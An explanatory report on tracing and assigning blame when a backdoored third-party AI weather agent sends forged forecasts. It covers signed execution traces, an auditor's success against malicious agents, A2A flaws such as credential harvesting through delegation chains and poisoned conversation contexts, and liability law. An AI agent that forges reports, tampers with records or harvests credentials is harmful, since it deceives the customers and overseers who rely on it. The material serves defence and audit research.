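A weather agent can sign each forecast with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the forecast and that nobody has changed it since.

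Digital signatures help settle disputes over where a false report came from. If the planning agent's log contains a forecast of 40 millimetres of rain an hour, the weather agent's operator could claim that the customer edited the log. That claim isn't plausible if the forecast carries the operator's signature. Signatures also protect an honest supplier from a customer that invents a bad forecast. An encrypted connection can't replace them, because it lets the planner verify who is replying at the time but usually leaves no evidence that would convince a third party later.

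A backdoored agent signs its forged forecasts with the same key as its genuine ones, no matter who planted the backdoor, so a signature doesn't show that a forecast is true.

Signed forecasts could still help expose a backdoor aimed at one customer. If two customers ask about the same airport in the same minute and receive signed forecasts of 3 and 40 millimetres, the supplier has to explain the difference. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a new radar image that arrived between the requests, but not if the same customer's forecasts keep differing from the others. The customers would have to share their forecasts, which competitors may not want to do.

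### A chain of signed messages

A forecast may depend on the work of several agents. If each signs only its own message, an agent in the middle can leave out an earlier message or substitute an old one. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, link the signatures in a record they call the Verified Execution Trace. They designed it for teams with no central planner, in which each agent does part of a task and passes the rest on. With a radar agent and a forecasting agent, it would work as follows:

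1. The logistics company signs a request that contains a task number, a deadline and a list of the agents allowed to work on it.
2. The radar agent measures 4 millimetres an hour. It writes a message with this result, the remaining work and a hash of the company's request, then signs the message and sends it on with the request.
3. The forecasting agent checks the signatures and hashes, the deadline, and that nobody has changed the company's terms. It adds its forecast and a hash of the radar agent's message, and signs.
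4. The company receives the forecast with the whole chain, which it can give to an auditor.

Suppose the forecasting agent reports 40 millimetres and attributes the figure to the radar agent. If it changes the 4 in the radar agent's message to 40, the radar agent's signature no longer matches. Likewise, if the radar agent later signs a different reading to replace the original, the new message won't match the hash that the forecasting agent recorded.

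Laws and colleagues prove that a malicious agent can't fake an honest agent's message, or change what came before it, without forging a signature or finding two messages with the same hash. Cryptographers consider both infeasible with well-designed signature schemes and hash functions. If an agent signs two different messages for the same step of a task, the pair is proof that it is malicious.

The auditor can't always trace a fault to a single agent. If the forecasting agent reports that the radar agent's signature was invalid, the auditor can't tell whether the radar agent sent a bad signature or the forecasting agent made a false report, so it holds both responsible. It does the same when a task stalls between two agents.

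The proofs assume that malicious agents don't collude, although one attacker could run several suppliers under different names. The chain also covers only agents that take part in it. If a weather agent buys radar data from a company outside the scheme, the trace contains the agent's forecast but not the readings it was based on.

The protocol itself is cheap. Signing and checking took milliseconds per task, while the tasks took about 45 seconds with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

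### How often the auditor named the right agent

Laws and colleagues tested 13 attacks on teams of four agents. Each agent held facts that the others lacked, so the team had to combine those facts to solve the task. In each run, one randomly chosen agent was malicious. The table shows the five attacks meant to produce a wrong answer.

| What the malicious agent did | Tasks ruined, GPT-6.1 Sol | Tasks ruined, Qwen3.8-27B | Attacker among those blamed |
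|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the user a wrong answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Told another agent to give a wrong answer | 86% | 91% | 99% |
| Passed on a false intermediate result | 46% | 86% | 83% |
| Rewrote the user's task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Altered the record of completed work | 43% | 56% | 100% |

The percentages of ruined tasks count only tasks that the team solved without an attacker, and only runs where the task reached the malicious agent. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the task reached the agent that gave wrong answers 71% of the time, so that attack ruined about 71% of the tasks the team would otherwise have solved. Other attacks multiplied the amount of text the models processed by up to 7.7 and the running time by up to 3.2. Others extracted up to 94% of the relevant past tasks in another agent's memory.

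The auditor first checks the signatures and hashes. If they are valid, a language model reads a summary of each step and flags the likely malicious agent. Across all 13 attacks, the attacker was among those blamed 98% of the time on average. In four of the attacks, the agents' own checks caught the tampering during the task, which left two suspects each time. In the other nine, the language model flagged one agent and was right about 97% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess among four agents.

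The language model is told that exactly one agent is an adversary, and that it must choose one even if none is obviously malicious. (Elsewhere, the paper describes the setting as having at most one adversary.) Because the model doesn't decide whether an attack has happened, the 98% is not a detection rate for everyday use. Laws and colleagues intend a user to call the auditor after noticing something wrong, such as an incorrect answer or an unusually slow task.

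Suppose a company audits 100 cancellations where no storm came, and a backdoor caused two of them. The auditor would name a culprit in all 100 cases. Even if it identified the right agent in both backdoor cases, it would have accused an honest agent in the other 98.

A forged forecast is most like the false intermediate result, on which the auditor did worst. In that test, other agents held facts that could help expose it. But if a trace contains only a request and a forecast of 40 millimetres, the auditor has nothing to compare the figure with, so the company would have to add rain gauge readings or another supplier's forecast.

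The auditor's instructions also made a large difference. With a prompt adapted from research on honest failures, the auditor identified the agent that passed on the false result only 49% of the time. Giving it a list of the possible attacks raised the figure from 83% to 88%, but someone investigating a new kind of attack wouldn't have such a list.

### Records that link a report to its effect

The company also has to show that the false report caused the cancellation. Liu and colleagues used the harmful runs in *Agent-Canary-Mas* to test which records an investigator needs for this. They asked the same language model to identify the responsible agent from each of two sets of records for every run. One set contained only the protocol's ordinary logs. The other added records linking the selection of an agent, the delivery of its message, another agent's use of that message, and the effect on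 the task.

They scored the answers with F1, which combines *precision* (the share of the named agents that are guilty) with *recall* (the share of the guilty agents that it names):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If one agent is at fault and the model flags both that agent and one that is not, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%.

| Protocol | Ordinary logs | With linked records |
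|---|---|---|
| A2A | 20.0% | 100% |
| ANP | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| BCS | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Average | 29.7% | 95.5% |

The ordinary logs were detailed. A2A's logs often recorded the same delivery several times but didn't show why the client had chosen an agent or which decision first relied on its answer. ANP's logs recorded identities and connections but not who used a reply. BCS did best because a central service already recorded the sessions and routes.

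Like the auditor's 98%, these scores apply only to runs already known to be harmful. The researchers also controlled every agent, whereas a logistics company can't record what happens inside its supplier's systems. For a forged forecast, however, the company can record all four links itself:

| Link | Example for a cancelled flight |
|---|---|
| Selection | The planner chose this supplier, with the reason and the alternatives |
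| Delivery | The signed forecast of 40 millimetres an hour arrived at 06:12 |
| Use | The planner applied the rule "cancel above 20" to that figure |
| Effect | The planner cancelled the flight at 06:13 |

A gauge reading of 2 millimetres at the departure time would then show that the forecast was wrong, though not that anybody forged it.

To find a backdoor, an investigator would have to look for a pattern in many forecasts. Suppose the supplier normally raises a false alarm on 3% of calm days, but raised one on 12 of the last 100 calm days at one airport. If errors are independent, the chance of at least 12 is about 1 in 20,000. But an investigator who searches 200 airports has about a 1% chance of finding that many false alarms at one or more of them by chance. Even a real pattern could come from a model that misjudges local fog. The investigator would need the operator's code, model and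 update history to tell such a flaw from a backdoor.

Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues point out that agent identifiers, monitoring and activity logs are neither standardized nor mandatory, and that they raise costs and privacy concerns. They also argue that agents could become easier to audit than the people they replace, because software can record each decision in a structured form as it acts.

### Gaps in A2A's identities and records

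A2A makes tracing harder because it doesn't pass identities along a chain of agents, so each agent knows only its immediate caller. *A2ABREAK*, by Lotfi and colleagues, describes an attack in which a malicious agent in the middle of a chain exploits this to collect login credentials. The request for credentials travels back to the user, who can't tell which agent made it. Someone investigating a false forecast would have a similar problem if the weather agent had passed the job to another agent.

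A false report can also come from a contaminated conversation history. A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier but doesn't assign the context an owner. Another client that has logged in and knows the identifier can add its own task, and the agent then uses the altered history to answer later requests. The victim could receive a false forecast because of another customer's message, even if the supplier's code and model were clean.

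Lotfi and colleagues propose binding each context to its creator and recording the original requester and the whole delegation chain in a signed token. They checked formal models of both weaknesses, and in each case the proposed addition fixed the problem. They reported both weaknesses to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes to the specification. They also propose that outside bodies certify the skills that agents advertise. Customers could then hold the certifier accountable too, but a certificate wouldn't cover what the agent does on a particular day.

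### Reputation scores

A reputation score could warn other customers about a supplier that has sent false reports. The simplest score is the share of answers that were correct, but a rare lie barely lowers it. A supplier that lies once in 10,000 answers can still score 99.99%.

An honest supplier might make 100 errors in 10,000 answers, each costing the customer $50, for a total of $5,000. A backdoored supplier might make no honest errors but send one forged storm report that costs the customer $45,000.

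| Supplier | Accuracy | Total loss | Loss per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 99% | $5,000 | $0.50 |
| Backdoored | 99.99% | $45,000 | $4.50 |

The backdoored supplier has the better accuracy, but weighting its error by the harm makes it nine times worse than the honest one.

However, the weighted score changes only after the harm has happened. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a lie, a supplier has about a 61% chance of giving 5,000 answers without one, and its record stays perfect until the first lie. The score also can't distinguish a lie from an honest forecaster's one disastrous mistake, and part of the loss may be the customer's fault for setting a bad threshold. Signed reports would stop competitors from inventing a forecast, but competitors could still exaggerate how much they lost because of it.

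Reputation may work better for narrowing down suspects. Suppose the auditor has blamed ten pairs of agents for broken signatures, and one agent appears in all ten, each time with a different partner. Laws and colleagues suggest using repeated involvement like this to focus blame on the malicious agent. They also warn that existing reputation systems for agents rely on agents' reports of their own behaviour, which a malicious agent can falsify.

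### What current guidance recommends

Most guidance on third-party agents is voluntary and covers general security more than false data. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces a list of ten risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security advice. A backdoored weather agent fits the supply chain entry, which according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* covers compromised tools, prompts, plugins and agents. The harm it causes fits the entry on cascading failures, in which false signals spread through automated systems. The entry on insecure communication between agents is less relevant because it concerns spoofed or unprotected messages, and the false forecast does come from the supplier.

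NIST, the US standards agency, is still developing its advice on agents. In January, it published a request in the Federal Register (2026) for information on securing them. According to the notice, some organisations already apply *least privilege*, which means giving each agent only the permissions it needs. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, contains questions about how companies should identify agents but no rules. In a blog post, NIST argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials because shared credentials create gaps in accountability. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agent systems and ways to mitigate them, which is open for comment until 18 December.

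The most detailed US advice on incidents is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which recommends keeping evidence, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It defines an incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. A planner that cancels a flight because of a forged forecast has followed its operator's policy, so the cancellation probably doesn't meet this definition, but a company could still use the same practices to respond to it.

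Voluntary advice can become harder to ignore over time. The law firm Pillsbury expects NIST's work on agents may lead to guidance that influences purchasing requirements, vendor checks and possibly the supervision of regulated industries. A court might also use such guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

### When the operator was deceived too

A trace leads to the weather agent's operator even if someone else planted the backdoor. Whether the operator has to pay depends largely on its contract. If the operator guaranteed accurate data, it may be liable even though it was deceived. If it promised only reasonable care, the customer has to show that it was careless, for example because it used a stranger's model without scanning it or installed updates without review. In that case, an operator that took sensible precautions but missed a well-hidden backdoor might owe nothing.

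The contract may also cap what the customer can recover. Suppose the cap is one year's fees, and the customer buys one $2 forecast a day for one airport. The customer could then recover at most $730 of the $45,000 that a forged storm report wastes. If it bought forecasts for 200 airports, the cap would be $146,000, enough to cover the forged storm report but not the expected loss of $180,000 from hiding a storm.

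Many legal systems don't let a company limit its liability for its own fraud. Evidence that the operator planted the backdoor itself could therefore help the customer far more than evidence that its agent sent the false report. Signatures and traces show only that the agent sent the report, so a contract should also give the customer access to the operator's code, model versions and update records after a serious error.

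A deceived operator can try to recover its losses from whoever planted the backdoor, but it may never identify an intruder. The publisher of a free model may be anonymous, and open-source licences usually disclaim any warranty, so the operator and its customer may have to bear the loss between them.

Companies can't easily shift responsibility to their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who got wrong information about fares from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the information accurate. The ruling concerned a small claim and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the same reasoning could apply to the operator of a weather agent, or to a logistics company whose planner gives customers false information.

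Product-liability law matters more when someone is injured. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not negligence. A manufacturer also doesn't escape liability merely because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage, so a company deceived by a false report could still be liable.

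Only people, not businesses, can claim compensation under the directive, so a logistics company couldn't use it to recover the cost of a needless cancellation. The driver of a truck sent into a storm that the forecast concealed might have a claim, depending on how the forecast reached the truck. Information alone is not a product under the directive, but a digital service built into a product can count as a component. The directive gives the example of traffic data for a navigation system. A weather feed built into the truck's route planner looks similar, but a forecast that a dispatcher buys separately may fall outside the rules.

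The logistics company may also bear some responsibility. If it sent the truck out based on one supplier's forecast when a second cost $2, the driver could argue that the company failed to take reasonable care. The weather agent's operator could use the same argument to reduce what it owes the company.
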